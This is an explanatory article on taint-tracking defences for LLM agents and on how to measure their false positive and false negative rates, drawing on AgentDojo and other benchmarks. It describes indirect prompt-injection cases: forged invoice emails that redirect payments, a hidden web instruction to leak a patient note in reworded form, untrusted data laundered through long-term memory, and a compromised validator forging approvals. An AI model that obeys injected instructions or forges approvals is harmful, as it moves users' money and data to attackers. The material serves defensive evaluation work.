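# Measuring false positives and false negatives of taint-tracking defences for LLM agents

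## Taint tracking in LLM agents and its two kinds of error

Taint tracking is a computer security technique for following data through a running system. Software labels data from chosen sources, copies the label to anything derived from that data, and checks the labels before taking an action with outside effects. Dorothy Denning's 1976 lattice model supplied the theory, and TaintDroid later used run-time tracking to catch Android apps leaking private data. Security researchers now apply the idea to agents built on large language models (LLMs), mainly to stop outsiders from steering an agent through the text it reads and to prevent leaks of private data.

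A taint-tracking defence can stop a harmless action, which is a false positive, or let a harmful one through, which is a false negative. Reducing one kind of error often increases the other, as was true well before LLMs. Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley give the example of tcpdump, a program that displays network traffic, in *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis*. Tcpdump uses the first byte of each packet to look up the routine that will print the packet. If a tracker taints every value looked up this way, it raises an alarm on practically every normal run of tcpdump. Leaving these values untainted lets an attacker choose where a vulnerable program jumps next.

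### Agents, tool calls and injected instructions

An LLM agent combines a language model, which on its own only produces text, with memory, outside data and tools. Tools are functions that read or change something, such as those that search a mailbox, query a database or send a payment. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's work as a cycle. The user gives a task, and the agent's software assembles a prompt from that request, its standing instructions, earlier results and a list of available tools. The model proposes a tool call, the software executes it, and the agent either answers the user or repeats the cycle.

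A tool call is a structured request that names a function and the arguments to run it with, such as `send_money(recipient, amount)`. The model only writes the request. The surrounding application executes or refuses it, as Costa, Köpf and colleagues point out in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). A taint-tracking defence checks the request before the application executes it.

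After each call, the software adds the result to the conversation and passes the whole conversation back to the model, so strangers' text ends up beside the user's instructions. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in content that the agent will read while doing its task. In a typical example from AgentDojo, a widely used suite of simulated office and banking tasks, the user asks the assistant to pay the bill in a text file. The file contains a message, supposedly from the user, asking for a transfer to a different account first. In the run that *NOMOS* (2026) reproduces, the agent obeyed and proposed a payment of 50 to the attacker's account.

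Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they predict the next token from all the text so far, with no inherent line between data and instruction. Britain's cyber-security agency, the NCSC, warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that this vulnerability may never be completely fixed. Newer models resist injections better. Shim and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on injections one-sixth as often as a production model from four months earlier. But attackers are already planting injections on the open web. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, cite a crawl of 1.2 billion web addresses that found 15,300 injections. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency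 payments.

### Labels and the join rule

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) defines a source as a tool whose results may contain text that an attacker controls, and a sink as a tool whose use may have a security-relevant effect. Defences that also protect secrets treat private files and databases as sources too. A tool can be both a source and a sink. For example, a web search returns text written by strangers and sends information to the outside world in its query.

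Most agent defences use two kinds of label. An integrity label records whether the data comes from a trusted origin (T) or an untrusted one (U). A confidentiality label records who may see the data, either as public or secret or as a list of permitted readers. The two labels are independent. For example, a stranger's blog post is public and untrusted, while the company's salary table is secret and trusted. Other schemas also label kinds of risk, such as credential access and code execution in *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026).

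Propagation is the set of rules by which new data inherits labels. Its core is the join, written ⊔, which gives data made from several inputs the most restrictive combination of their labels. If z comes from x and y, then

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y).

For integrity, T ⊔ U = U: one untrusted ingredient makes the result untrusted. For lists of readers the join is the intersection, since only someone entitled to see both inputs may see what came out of them. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* works through a case with two emails. Alex asks an assistant to deal with unanswered mail. Priya has sent a preview of the quarterly sales, with the readers {Alex, Priya}. Marco, who has no right to the figures yet, has written to ask about them, and his email has the readers {Alex, Marco}. Any reply the assistant drafts after reading both carries

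{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

so the assistant may not send it to Marco on its own authority. Neither email was for Alex alone, yet the reply is. A join can be stricter than every input that went into it.

A taint tracker can follow which values enter a calculation in an ordinary program but not inside an LLM, so by default it gives the model's output the join of all the labels in its context. One untrusted web page then makes every later output untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the end state label explosion, in which all data carries all labels and the labels no longer distinguish anything. A common remedy is to keep untrusted results out of the main model's context. The software stores them in variables, which the main model can pass to tools by name, and a second, quarantined model without tools extracts particular values on request. Costa and colleagues'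 FIDES, a Microsoft agent design, works this way.

### The check before a tool call

Before a tool runs, a policy engine compares the labels on the proposed call with the rule for that tool, then allows the call, denies it or asks a person. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that two rules cover most practical cases. Under the trusted-action rule, a consequential call may proceed only if the agent decided on it in a trusted context. Under the permitted-flow rule, data may go out only to people already entitled to read it. By itself, this rule limits where data can end up but does not stop an injection, because the attacker's text can still determine the action. Rules can also set different requirements for different arguments of a call. Costa and colleagues give the example of a messaging tool whose recipient must come from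 a trusted context, while the body of the message may draw on a web search.

Strict labels would make many ordinary tasks impossible, so these systems allow two exceptions. Endorsement relabels chosen untrusted data as trusted, and declassification permits the release of chosen secret data. Kolluri and colleagues show how endorsement can reduce the number of human decisions. If a harmless email lists ten jobs and each needs a consequential call, a person can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. They leave declassification out of their agent because, they argue, whether to release a secret depends too much on the situation for a blanket permission.

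Attackers can also target endorsement. Suppose an agent looks for a Python package that prints coloured text and finds the name `termcolor` in a forum post. Seip and colleagues argue that asking another LLM whether the name is right is unsafe, because a malicious value can be written to persuade that LLM. In their design, a component that never sees the candidate works out the expected answer from trusted sources, and a plain comparison checks the candidate against it. The attacker can make that comparison fail but cannot get a value of their own choosing through it. Costa and colleagues allow a policy to accept a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted text, since one bit gives an attacker little influence. Seip and colleagues reply that one bit can be enough to send an agent down the wrong branch.

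### Explicit and implicit flows

A flow is explicit when content from the source appears at the sink, whether copied or reworded, and implicit when the content only changes what the agent decides. Cai and colleagues illustrate the explicit kind with a research assistant that visits a web page containing a hidden instruction to include a confidential patient note in the final memo, but in polished language. The resulting memo gives away the diagnosis and treatment without repeating any of the note's sentences, so a search for matching strings would find nothing.

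For the implicit kind, they use a poisoned search result stating that all findings must be sent to an outside address before any code runs. The agent, which would normally have run some code, calls a web-upload tool instead. The page changed the agent's choice of tool, but the address in the call was also copied from the page, so the example is not purely implicit. Shim and colleagues give a clearer example, in which an attacker asks an agent to tidy a list that mixes real private records with invented ones. The agent refuses to delete some entries, and the refusals show which records are real even though the agent has written nothing secret.

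Implicit flows are hard for any tracker that watches a program run. In the line "if x = 1 then set y to 1", the value of y reveals something about x, but a tracker following a single run observes only the branch taken and, as Schwartz and colleagues explain, cannot determine the dependence from that. Analysts can look for branches in the source code of conventional software, but an LLM has no equivalent code to inspect.

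Implicit influence is harder to handle with confidentiality labels than with integrity labels. Integrity labels can cover it crudely, because if the whole context is untrusted, so is any decision the model makes in it, even when the tool call contains none of the attacker's text. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) similarly concludes from recent defences that harm can come from influence as well as content. For confidentiality, Costa and colleagues' formal guarantee covers only direct flows, so someone who can watch the sequence of tool calls may still infer part of a secret. Preventing this would in effect mean forbidding any publicly visible action after the agent has read anything secret, which they judge too restrictive to use.

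### One invoice, four outcomes

For example, a company assistant might have access to a mailbox, a supplier register maintained by finance staff, and a payment tool. A user asks it to pay a supplier's October invoice, which has arrived by email. The taint tracker labels emails as untrusted because anyone can write to the mailbox, and labels the user's request and the register as trusted. The payment tool's rule requires the decision to pay and the account number to be trusted, but allows the amount to come from the email.

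In the ordinary case, the assistant leaves the email in a variable, gets the amount, €1,200, from the quarantined model, and looks up the account number in the register. The decision and the account number are both trusted, so the policy engine correctly permits the call and the supplier gets the money.

Now suppose the email is forged and says that the supplier has changed banks. The assistant takes the account number from the email, the number carries the untrusted label into the payment call, and the policy engine correctly blocks the payment. The attack is realistic. In *GreyZone*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted a note in an invoice for a multi-agent banking assistant. In one run, the assistant chose "Alice" as the payee instead of the registered vendor, Contoso Ltd. It then asked the user to confirm, and the test ended there with no money sent. *TraceGrant* (2026) compares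 two runs on an AgentDojo invoice that differ only in the injected text. The payment went through in the clean run. In the other, the injection changed both the recipient and the amount, and the check rejected the transfer before it was made.

A false positive occurs if the assistant opens the genuine email in full instead of leaving it in the variable. The context is then untrusted, and so is every decision the assistant makes in it. It proposes paying the right amount to the right account, taken from the register, and the policy engine blocks the payment even though no attacker was involved. A more awkward false positive arises when the supplier really has changed banks. The new account number then exists only in the email, and it gets the same label as the forger's number because labels record only where a number came from, not whether it is correct. Telling the two emails apart takes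 outside evidence, such as a phone call to the supplier followed by an endorsement.

The false negative starts a week earlier, when the assistant reads the forged email and saves the "new bank details" in its long-term notes, which store the text but not the label. When the user asks for the October payment, the assistant retrieves the details from its notes. The policy treats those notes as trusted, so it allows the payment to the attacker. Cai and colleagues include the same loss of the label in one of their test cases, where a confidential forecast is saved to memory in one session and appears in a report three days later without its label.

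### Where error enters

Schwartz and colleagues call a wrongly present label "overtainting" and a wrongly missing one "undertainting". A wrong label does not always cause a wrong decision. For example, if an overtainted value never reaches a sink, the defence blocks nothing because of it. An accurate label also still leads to a false positive if the rule is too strict. Errors can enter at four points.

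1. The source is not labelled. Outside text comes in as trusted, every later step works as designed, and the attack passes. Agents that operate a computer through screenshots are badly exposed, because the application's own buttons and strangers' comments share one image. Seip and colleagues found that an earlier masking method, with the model Qwen3.8-27B doing the labelling, missed 44.1% of untrusted free text. Their own system hides everything by default and reveals only what a rule marks as safe, and it missed none. They accept the opposite mistake, hiding a trusted button, because it costs the agent usefulness and not safety.

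2. The label is lost on the way. Memory that stores text without its label does this, and so does a tracker that looks for copied strings after a model has reworded them. Implicit flows belong here too, wherever the tracker follows content alone. The result is a false negative.

3. The label spreads too far. The join over a whole context marks decisions and values that the untrusted text never influenced, and harmless actions fail the check.

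4. The rule at the sink is wrong. This can produce either error, even with perfect labels. The invoice rule above lets the amount come from the email, so a dishonest supplier who writes €12,000 for €1,200 gets paid. The rule in *NOMOS* that stopped the AgentDojo transfer requires a recipient whom the user has named or who already appears in the account's history, and it would also stop an honest first payment to a new supplier whom the user had not named. Enforcement cannot reveal such mistakes: as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes, enforcing a policy does not establish that the policy captures what the user meant.

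## From blocked and permitted actions to error rates

Testers measure both kinds of error by running the agent on tasks whose correct outcome they know and counting the actions the defence blocks and permits. Suppose a test has 100 benign runs and 100 attack runs, where a run is one complete execution of a task. Each attack run repeats one of the benign tasks with an injection added, so the runs form 100 pairs.

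In 12 of the benign runs, the defence blocks a harmless call. The agent finds another way to finish 4 of those tasks and fails the other 8. In the other 88 benign runs, the defence blocks nothing, but the agent fails 6 tasks through its own mistakes, so it completes 86 of the 100 tasks. In the attack runs, the model ignores the injection 40 times and proposes the attacker's action 60 times. The defence blocks 51 of these proposals, and the 9 it lets through all do harm. Seven of these 9 attack runs are paired with a benign run that succeeded.

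| Rate | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR) | attack runs ending in harm ÷ all attack runs | 9/100 = 9% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | harmful proposals let through ÷ all harmful proposals | 9/60 = 15% |
| Recall | harmful proposals blocked ÷ all harmful proposals | 51/60 = 85% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | benign runs with a wrong block ÷ all benign runs | 12/100 = 12% |
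| Task completion rate (TCR) | benign runs completed ÷ all benign runs | 86/100 = 86% |
| Precision | runs rightly blocked ÷ all blocked runs | 51/63 = 81% |
| Paired success | pairs with the benign task done and no harm in the attack run ÷ all pairs | 79/100 = 79% |

Recall and the FNR always add up to 100%. Paired success must be counted separately, because a TCR of 86% and an ASR of 9% are compatible with a paired success rate anywhere from 77% to 86%, depending on how often both failures occur in the same pair. A defence cannot raise paired success by refusing everything, but a pair can still count as a success when the model ignores the attack without the defence's help. On one benchmark, Dai and colleagues record paired success of 27.2% for a system with no defence. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter score for customer-service agents under pressure from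 manipulative users. The agent earns credit only for an explicit safe refusal, and only in proportion to its success on matching legitimate requests.

### Attack success is not the miss rate

The ASR in the example is lower than the FNR because it also counts the 40 attacks that the model ignored. If every harmful call that gets through does harm,

ASR = (share of attack runs with a harmful proposal) × FNR,

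which here is 60% × 15% = 9%. With a model that proposed the attacker's action in only 10 of the 100 runs, the same defence would show an ASR of 1.5% without being any better.

An undefended agent can have an ASR of zero. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, ran the small model Llama 3.1 8B through 43 attacks with no defence. The model read the injected text in 41 of them and never followed its instructions. An earlier test harness had given the same model an ASR of 62.8%. That harness had failed to deliver 39 of its 43 injections, and it counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the attacker's target tool, even if the user's task needed that tool. On 258 recorded attack runs, checking the arguments of each call instead of the tool's name cut the measured ASR from 21.7% to 1.2%.

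*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) measures how often the model proposes the attacker's call separately from how often the attacker's goal is achieved. With a monitor that allows only the calls a task needs, Qwen2.5-1.5B proposed the attacker's call in 64% of 156 attack runs, and the attacker's goal was achieved in 1.3%. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the monitor an FNR of about 2%. In another test, with the larger Qwen2.5-7B and an injection detector in front of the monitor, the model never proposed the attacker's call. The ASR was therefore 0%, but the monitor's FNR was undefined (0/0) because it had no such calls to block.

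Some researchers replay old logs instead of running the agent again. Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, reports that an audit of recorded runs would have cut the attack success rate from 45.7% to 3.3%, which means it would have missed about 7% of the attacks that had worked. This estimate assumes that the agent would not find another way to cause the same harm after the audit blocked its call, which a replay cannot test.

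The opposite mistake is to count attacks that never happened as misses. Cai and colleagues label each test scenario in advance by whether untrusted content should reach the sink. When they replaced the cheap model running the agent with Claude Opus 4.6, their tracker's measured recall fell from 0.935 to 0.547. They attribute the drop to the stronger model stopping some attacks before the sink, so there was no flow for the tracker to detect.

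The denominator can also include more than attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which analyses a public hacking competition, divides successful attacks by all chats with a model, including chats that participants never submitted. Logging each type of outcome separately avoids most of these problems. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) describes a scheme with separate categories for refusal by the model, partial delivery of the malicious content, interception by the defence, and penetration.

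### Lost tasks are not the false positive rate

Suppose that the agent in the invented test completes 93 benign tasks with the defence switched off. Switching it on lowers TCR by 7 percentage points, although the FPR is 12%. The drop in TCR is smaller than the FPR because four of the 12 blocked runs recovered and another would have failed even without the defence.

Recovery depends partly on what the agent learns from a refusal. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), guardrails written for the proof checker Lean stopped 1,702 calls on a suite of simulated customer-service tasks. Task success was 72.7% without guardrails, 70.9% with guardrails that gave feedback on each refusal, and 68.9% with guardrails that gave none. Many of the stopped calls broke the rules, so not all were false positives, but the stops had little effect on overall task success.

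A defence can raise the TCR. Aljumaily and colleagues found that their monitor raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's benign task completion from 50% to 71%, because it blocked unauthorised calls that the model made without any attacker. Estimating the FPR from the drop in TCR would give an impossible value of −21%.

Shaw points out that a system with no defence cannot wrongly reject anything, and lists a non-zero rate for such a system as a sign of a faulty measure. But Shaw's corrected false-rejection rate is still 100% minus the share of benign tasks in which the agent called every required tool. This gives 7.7% for GPT-5.6 Terra with no defence and 5.8% with either of two defences switched on. Dai and colleagues also report a small FPR for their undefended system. Both undefended figures are best read as failures that no defence caused, and only a log of actual blocks can give the FPR.

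### Calls, tasks and workflows

A harmless workflow might have five agents that each carry out a task of two calls. If the defence wrongly blocks one of the ten calls, the FPR is 10% by call, 20% by task and 100% by workflow. If the blocked agent completes its task another way, the share of workflows that fail is 0%.

Small error rates per call add up over long workflows. If each harmless call has an independent 1% chance of being wrongly blocked, a ten-call workflow has a 9.6% chance of at least one wrong block (1 − 0.99¹⁰). For attacks, counting by call can make the defence look better than it is, since an attacker may need only one success. If one is enough, a defence that blocks nine of ten harmful calls in a run has missed only 10% of the calls, but the attack has still succeeded. Retries also distort the count. If an agent makes the same wrongly blocked call five times, one wrong decision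 is counted as five.

The two error rates should also use the same definition of a stop. Shavit's audit can either block a call or flag it as suspicious. In one configuration it blocks a call in 8.8% of benign tasks, and Shavit's abstract reports this alongside an ASR of 4.3%. But that ASR assumes that the system withholds flagged calls too, and the same configuration flags a call in 27.6% of benign tasks, so 27.6% is the false positive rate that corresponds to the 4.3% ASR. The approval metrics cover whether a flag makes the user lose the task or only answer a question.

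### Uncertainty in small tests

A rate from 60 or 100 runs is only an estimate. For x errors in n independent runs, with p̂ = x/n and z = 1.96, the 95% Wilson interval is

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] ÷ (1 + z²/n).

The 95% Wilson interval is 8% to 26% for the invented false negative rate of 9 in 60, and 7% to 20% for the false positive rate of 12 in 100. The more familiar normal approximation gives an interval of zero width when a test finds no errors, as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares methods for small AI evaluations and recommends Wilson intervals for yes-or-no outcomes.

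With no errors, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit simplifies to z²/(n + z²). For 0 errors in 100 runs, the upper limit is 3.84/103.84 = 3.7%, so the true error rate could still be nearly 4%. Getting the upper limit below 1% takes 381 runs without an error. In Shaw's test of GPT-5.6 Terra, one of 43 attacks succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with the best defence. The intervals are 0.4% to 12.1% and 0% to 8.2%, so these results give no basis for ranking the two.

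Repeated runs of the same task add less information than their number suggests, because they share a prompt, a set of tools and a policy, and a fixed rule that misses a flow once tends to miss it again. Aljumaily and colleagues' strictest monitor let through 12 of 156 attack runs (7.7%) on Qwen2.5-7B. The runs covered 13 tasks, but all 12 misses came from one, in which the attacker had the agent falsify a pressure report. The Wilson interval, which treats the 156 runs as independent, is 4% to 13%. Resampling whole tasks gives 0% to 23% for an attacker who uses the best type of attack.

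If each task has m runs and the correlation between runs of the same task is ρ, then n runs carry about as much information about new tasks as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent runs. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found a median ρ of 0.744 for models solving coding problems. At that value, 20 tasks run five times each carry about as much information as 25 independent runs, and the upper confidence limit on the error rate when no errors are observed rises from 3.7% to about 13%. Repeated runs are more useful for measuring how a defence behaves on the tasks tested. For that purpose, the same paper found that the ordinary confidence interval is about twice as wide as it should be.

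Cai and colleagues run each scenario five times and count it as detected if their tracker flags it in at least three. This keeps repeats from inflating the sample, but a flow that the tracker misses in two of the five runs still counts as detected.

### Precision when attacks are rare

Precision depends on how many attacks the test contains. Let p be the share of runs in which the agent proposes something harmful. Out of N runs, the defence rightly blocks N × p × recall and wrongly blocks N × (1 − p) × FPR, so

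precision = p × recall ÷ [ p × recall + (1 − p) × FPR ].

The invented test had 60 harmful proposals and 100 benign runs, so the share of runs with a harmful proposal, p, is 0.375, and precision is 81%. If only 1% of runs contain a harmful proposal, the same defence has a precision of 6.7% and stops 14 harmless runs for every attack it stops. For half of its blocks to be correct at that 1% rate, its FPR would have to be below 0.9%.

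Published tests are usually far from such conditions. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets. One of the paper's own detectors caught 77% of hijacked sessions and flagged 19% of harmless ones. At an attack rate of 2%, its precision was 7.6%. Precision also depended on which harmless sessions were used, at 11.7% against ordinary ones and 3.9% against deliberately difficult ones. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports a similar decline for a detector of injected text, whose precision falls from 89% when one text in ten is an injection to 7% when one in a thousand is.

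The formula also applies to taint trackers. Cai and colleagues' tracker found 187 of 200 forbidden flows and raised 16 false alarms on 200 harmless scenarios, a precision of 92%. If 1% of runs contained a forbidden flow, the same error rates would give a precision of about 11%. Precision might be higher on ordinary traffic, since most of the false alarms came from scenarios built to look like forbidden flows.

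### When a stricter policy is worth its cost

Low precision does not by itself make a defence a bad bargain, because a missed attack can cost far more than a wrong block. With p as before, the expected cost of errors per run is

p × FNR × (cost of a miss) + (1 − p) × FPR × (cost of a false block).

A stricter policy usually lowers the FNR and raises the FPR. It is worth adopting if

p × (fall in FNR) × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (rise in FPR) × (cost of a false block).

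All the terms must use the same unit, whether calls, tasks or workflows. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) tests a policy gateway on 1,093 adversarial requests and 555 requests it should permit, at six settings of a risk threshold, where a lower threshold is stricter. The last column below applies the condition, assuming that 1% of requests are attacks, to give the number of false blocks that one miss must outweigh.

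| Threshold | Fall in missed attacks (points) | Rise in false blocks (points) | Cost ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 75 | 0.92 | 1.08 | 116 |
| 75 to 60 | 8.41 | 13.88 | 163 |
| 60 to 50 | 8.69 | 19.10 | 218 |
| 50 to 40 | 6.32 | 24.50 | 384 |
| 40 to 25 | 1.92 | 27.75 | 1,431 |

If a detector outputs a probability, its operator can apply the same reasoning to each case. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) derives the rule that an action should be blocked when the probability of an attack is at least 1/(1 + r), where r is how many times worse a miss is than a false block. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses r = 10 for security alerts, which gives a threshold of 9.1%. A taint tracker normally outputs labels rather than probabilities, so its operator has to compare whole policies.

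If a false block costs €10 of staff time and a missed attack costs the €1,200 of the October invoice, the cost ratio is 120. That is high enough to justify moving the threshold from 90 to 75, but not from 75 to 60. If attacks made up 2% of requests instead of 1%, the second step would need a ratio of only 81, so it would be justified too.

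## Test tasks and where their correct answers come from

Researchers testing taint trackers for agents often take their tasks and the correct outcomes from *AgentDojo* (2024) by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues. The suite contains no taint labels or policies, so each tester has to add their own, which can determine part of the result before any agent runs.

### How AgentDojo scores a run

AgentDojo simulates four environments, each with its own tools and invented data. It pairs every user task (a legitimate request) with every injection task (an attacker's goal) in the same environment. For example, a case in the Workspace environment might combine a question about the day's appointments with a planted instruction to email the attacker a Facebook security code. The first version had 629 cases.

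| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks | Attack cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Two short programs score each run. The utility function checks the agent's answer and the changes to the simulated data to decide whether the agent completed the user's task. The security function checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Debenedetti and colleagues use code rather than an LLM judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. They use the results to calculate the task completion rate without attacks, the attack success rate, and "utility under attack", the share of attack cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects. These rates don't measure how often a defence wrongly blocks an action, so a tester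 has to log wrong blocks separately on the 97 user tasks.

Most of the attacks in AgentDojo's original cases can be blocked by withholding tools that the user's task doesn't need. The tools the task does need are sufficient for the attack in only 17% of those cases, and a simple filter that withheld the others cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. *AgentDyn* (2026) extends AgentDojo with 560 harder cases, in which the agent has to plan as it goes and some of the instructions it finds in outside content are helpful. One document can contain both the injection and the information the task needs, so they can't be distinguished by a label recording the document's origin.

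### Versions and models

Papers that report AgentDojo scores differ in how much of the suite they run and which models they use. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in all four environments with GPT-4o and o1, and Kolluri and colleagues tested its successor, PRUDENTIA, with o3-mini, o4-mini and GPT-5. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, ran only the Slack tasks, with Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT 5.4. Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Steering*, ran only Workspace, with five open-weight models. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) has the widest coverage, with 13 models from six providers in all four environments.

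The suite has also changed. In their own copy, *agentdojo inspect*, US government researchers fixed bugs, removed some low-quality tasks and added Workspace attacks involving mass data theft. AgentDojo's maintainers have since adopted the new attacks and most of the fixes. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* attributes the extension to a joint exercise by the US and UK AI safety institutes. Summers and colleagues' Workspace test has 560 attack cases, up from 240. With 40 user tasks, that implies 14 injection tasks instead of six. Costa and colleagues count 36 injection tasks in total, compared with the original 27.

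The release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of agentdojo* list many corrections to the benchmark's scoring checks, including some to version 1.2. One early Workspace check could score an attack as failed when the model had carried it out correctly, which would hide a defence's false negative. Attack success rates from different versions are therefore not strictly comparable.

### Labels added by the tester

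A taint tracker needs labels on AgentDojo's data to work. Costa and colleagues inferred confidentiality labels from the tasks, for example by treating an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. They based integrity labels on the attacks. If any injection task plants text in the body of an email, for example, they labelled the body of every email untrusted. They labelled fields that no injection task targets as trusted. They considered judging which data an outsider could realistically alter, but chose this rule because it gives a clear baseline.

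The rule guarantees that every attack in the test starts in a labelled field. An unlabelled source, the first of the four points where errors can enter, is impossible by construction. Suppose that in real use a share m of attacks arrives through fields that nobody labelled, that all of these succeed, and that the defence misses a share e of the rest. Then

FNR = m + (1 − m) × e.

Costa and colleagues' labels set m to zero, so their test measures only e, the errors in carrying labels forward and enforcing the policy. If a defence scores perfectly, e is zero and its real false negative rate is m, which the test cannot estimate. That rate may be large. With the masking method that missed 44.1% of untrusted free text in Seip and colleagues' test, even flawless enforcement would miss 44.1% of attacks if attackers were as likely to use the missed text as the rest.

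The same rule raises the false positive rate in some cases and lowers it in others. It labels every email body untrusted, including those from the user's colleagues, which causes extra blocks. It also labels all other fields trusted, which prevents some blocks that more careful labelling would cause. In one banking task, the user wants the password changed if there has been a suspicious transaction. The agent saw the amounts and dates of recent transactions, which were labelled trusted, judged a large amount suspicious and changed the password. The policy allowed this because the context was still trusted. But an outsider who can pay money into an account also chooses the amount. If amounts had been labelled untrusted, the policy would have blocked the change.

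Labels can instead be based on who wrote the data. On WASP, a benchmark built on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, Kolluri and colleagues marked everything written by users as untrusted and the sites' own buttons and text boxes as trusted. This rule isn't based on where the attacks are, so in principle it could miss one, but WASP places all its injections in posts and issues, which users write. On AgentDojo, they take attack success to be zero by design, partly because they assume a person would reject any harmful call referred for approval. They state that their guarantee depends on someone having labelled the data appropriately and specified the policies correctly.

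### Policies derived from the answer key

The tester usually writes the policy too, sometimes already knowing the correct answers. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) built a chain of four agents: a supervisor, a researcher, a validator that reviews each task, and an executor that alone can change a database of emails. Their system does not track taint, but it has a similar policy check before each action. They wrote 60 tasks, marking 36 safe and 24 unsafe, and tried two attacks. In one, a compromised validator forges an approval. In the other, the researcher retrieves a document that falsely reports an approval.

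Given the forged approvals, the executor carried out every unsafe action with the check off and none with it on. But the policy in this first test was a copy of the safe and unsafe marks used for scoring. It forbade exactly the 24 tasks that counted as unsafe, so a false negative could occur only if the enforcement code failed. Safin and colleagues acknowledge that the result shows that the check can enforce a supplied policy, not that it can identify unsafe actions.

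They then repeated the test with a second policy, a handwritten list of the resources that each type of action may touch. This policy receives only the proposed action and the resources involved, not the marks. They ran each combination of attack and policy 180 times, three times for each task.

| Attack and outcome | Copied policy | Separately written policy |
|---|---|---|
| Forged approval: unsafe actions executed | 0% | 0% |
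| Forged approval: safe tasks blocked | 0% | 0% |
| Misleading document: unsafe actions executed | 0% | 0% |
| Misleading document: safe tasks blocked | 49.1% | 46.3% |

Tests with the misleading document provide little evidence about either policy. The validator, an LLM, treated the claimed approval as suspicious and rejected about half of the safe tasks. It also rejected all the unsafe ones, even with the policy check switched off.

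The forged approvals do test the policy, but the outcome was certain once the second policy agreed with the safe and unsafe labels on all 60 tasks, because two policies that give the same verdict on every task will block the same actions in every run. The main finding is therefore the agreement, which is based on few tasks. With 0 errors on 24 unsafe tasks, the upper limit of the 95% Wilson interval for the error rate on unsafe tasks is 13.8%, assuming the tasks are a random sample of unsafe requests.

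The tasks were not a random sample, since the same group wrote them and both policies. Safin and colleagues acknowledge this, and take the agreement as evidence that the implementation is not circular, but not as evidence that the policy is objectively correct. People who write both tasks and policies are likely to apply the same idea of "unsafe" throughout, so the test may leave out borderline requests that another administrator would judge differently. A stronger design would have a second team write the policy from the tools' documentation alone, before seeing any tasks.

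Summers and colleagues had a model, Opus 4.8, draft a policy for each benchmark task from the user's request and the tool descriptions. For a request to buy the same T-shirt again, the policy requires the product number to come from the matching entry in the user's order history. The researchers curated the policies for the first ten tasks by hand as examples for the model, and say they checked drafts against the benchmark's requirements. This check lets knowledge of the correct answers influence the policies, and it would not be available for a new request in ordinary use. Some policies were still too strict, which caused Kimi K2.5 to complete fewer AgentDojo tasks with the defence on.

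### Harmful outcomes and forbidden flows

AgentDojo's answer key marks harmful outcomes, such as money sent to an attacker. Summers and colleagues point out that most benchmarks check which tools the agent called and with what values, but not how the agent arrived at them. The answer key in Cai and colleagues' test set, TaintBench, instead marks flows from untrusted content to a sink.

These two kinds of key can disagree about the same action. Suppose the October invoice is genuine and the assistant copies the account number from the email instead of looking it up in the register. The number is correct, so blocking the payment is a false positive under an outcome key, but under a flow key the tracker is right to report that untrusted data has reached the payment tool. Cai and colleagues' definition of a flow would also cover a web page summary written exactly as the user asked, and they leave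 the user to confirm whether a reported flow is harmful.

Harm can also occur without any untrusted flow. In an example from Summers and colleagues, a user asks for Joyce's medical records and the agent, unable to find them, returns Jake's. An outcome key counts this as a failure, but a tracker that follows only outsiders' text has nothing to detect. For this reason, Cai and colleagues excluded 65 of the 144 cases in ToolEmu, an older benchmark of risky agent behaviour. Those cases involved ambiguous requests or direct instructions, so testing a tracker on them would have produced unavoidable "misses".

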